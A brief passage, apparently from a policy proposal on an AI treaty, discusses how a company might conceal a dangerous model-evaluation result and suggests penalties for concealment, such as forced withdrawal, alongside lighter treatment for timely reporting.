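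The calendar also assumes that the company reports the result. If it said nothing and an employee leaked the figures on 1 September, the model would have been in public use for almost six months before any hold began. The treaty could discourage concealment by letting a company that reports on time keep its vetted customers during the hold, while requiring one that conceals a result to withdraw the model from everyone.
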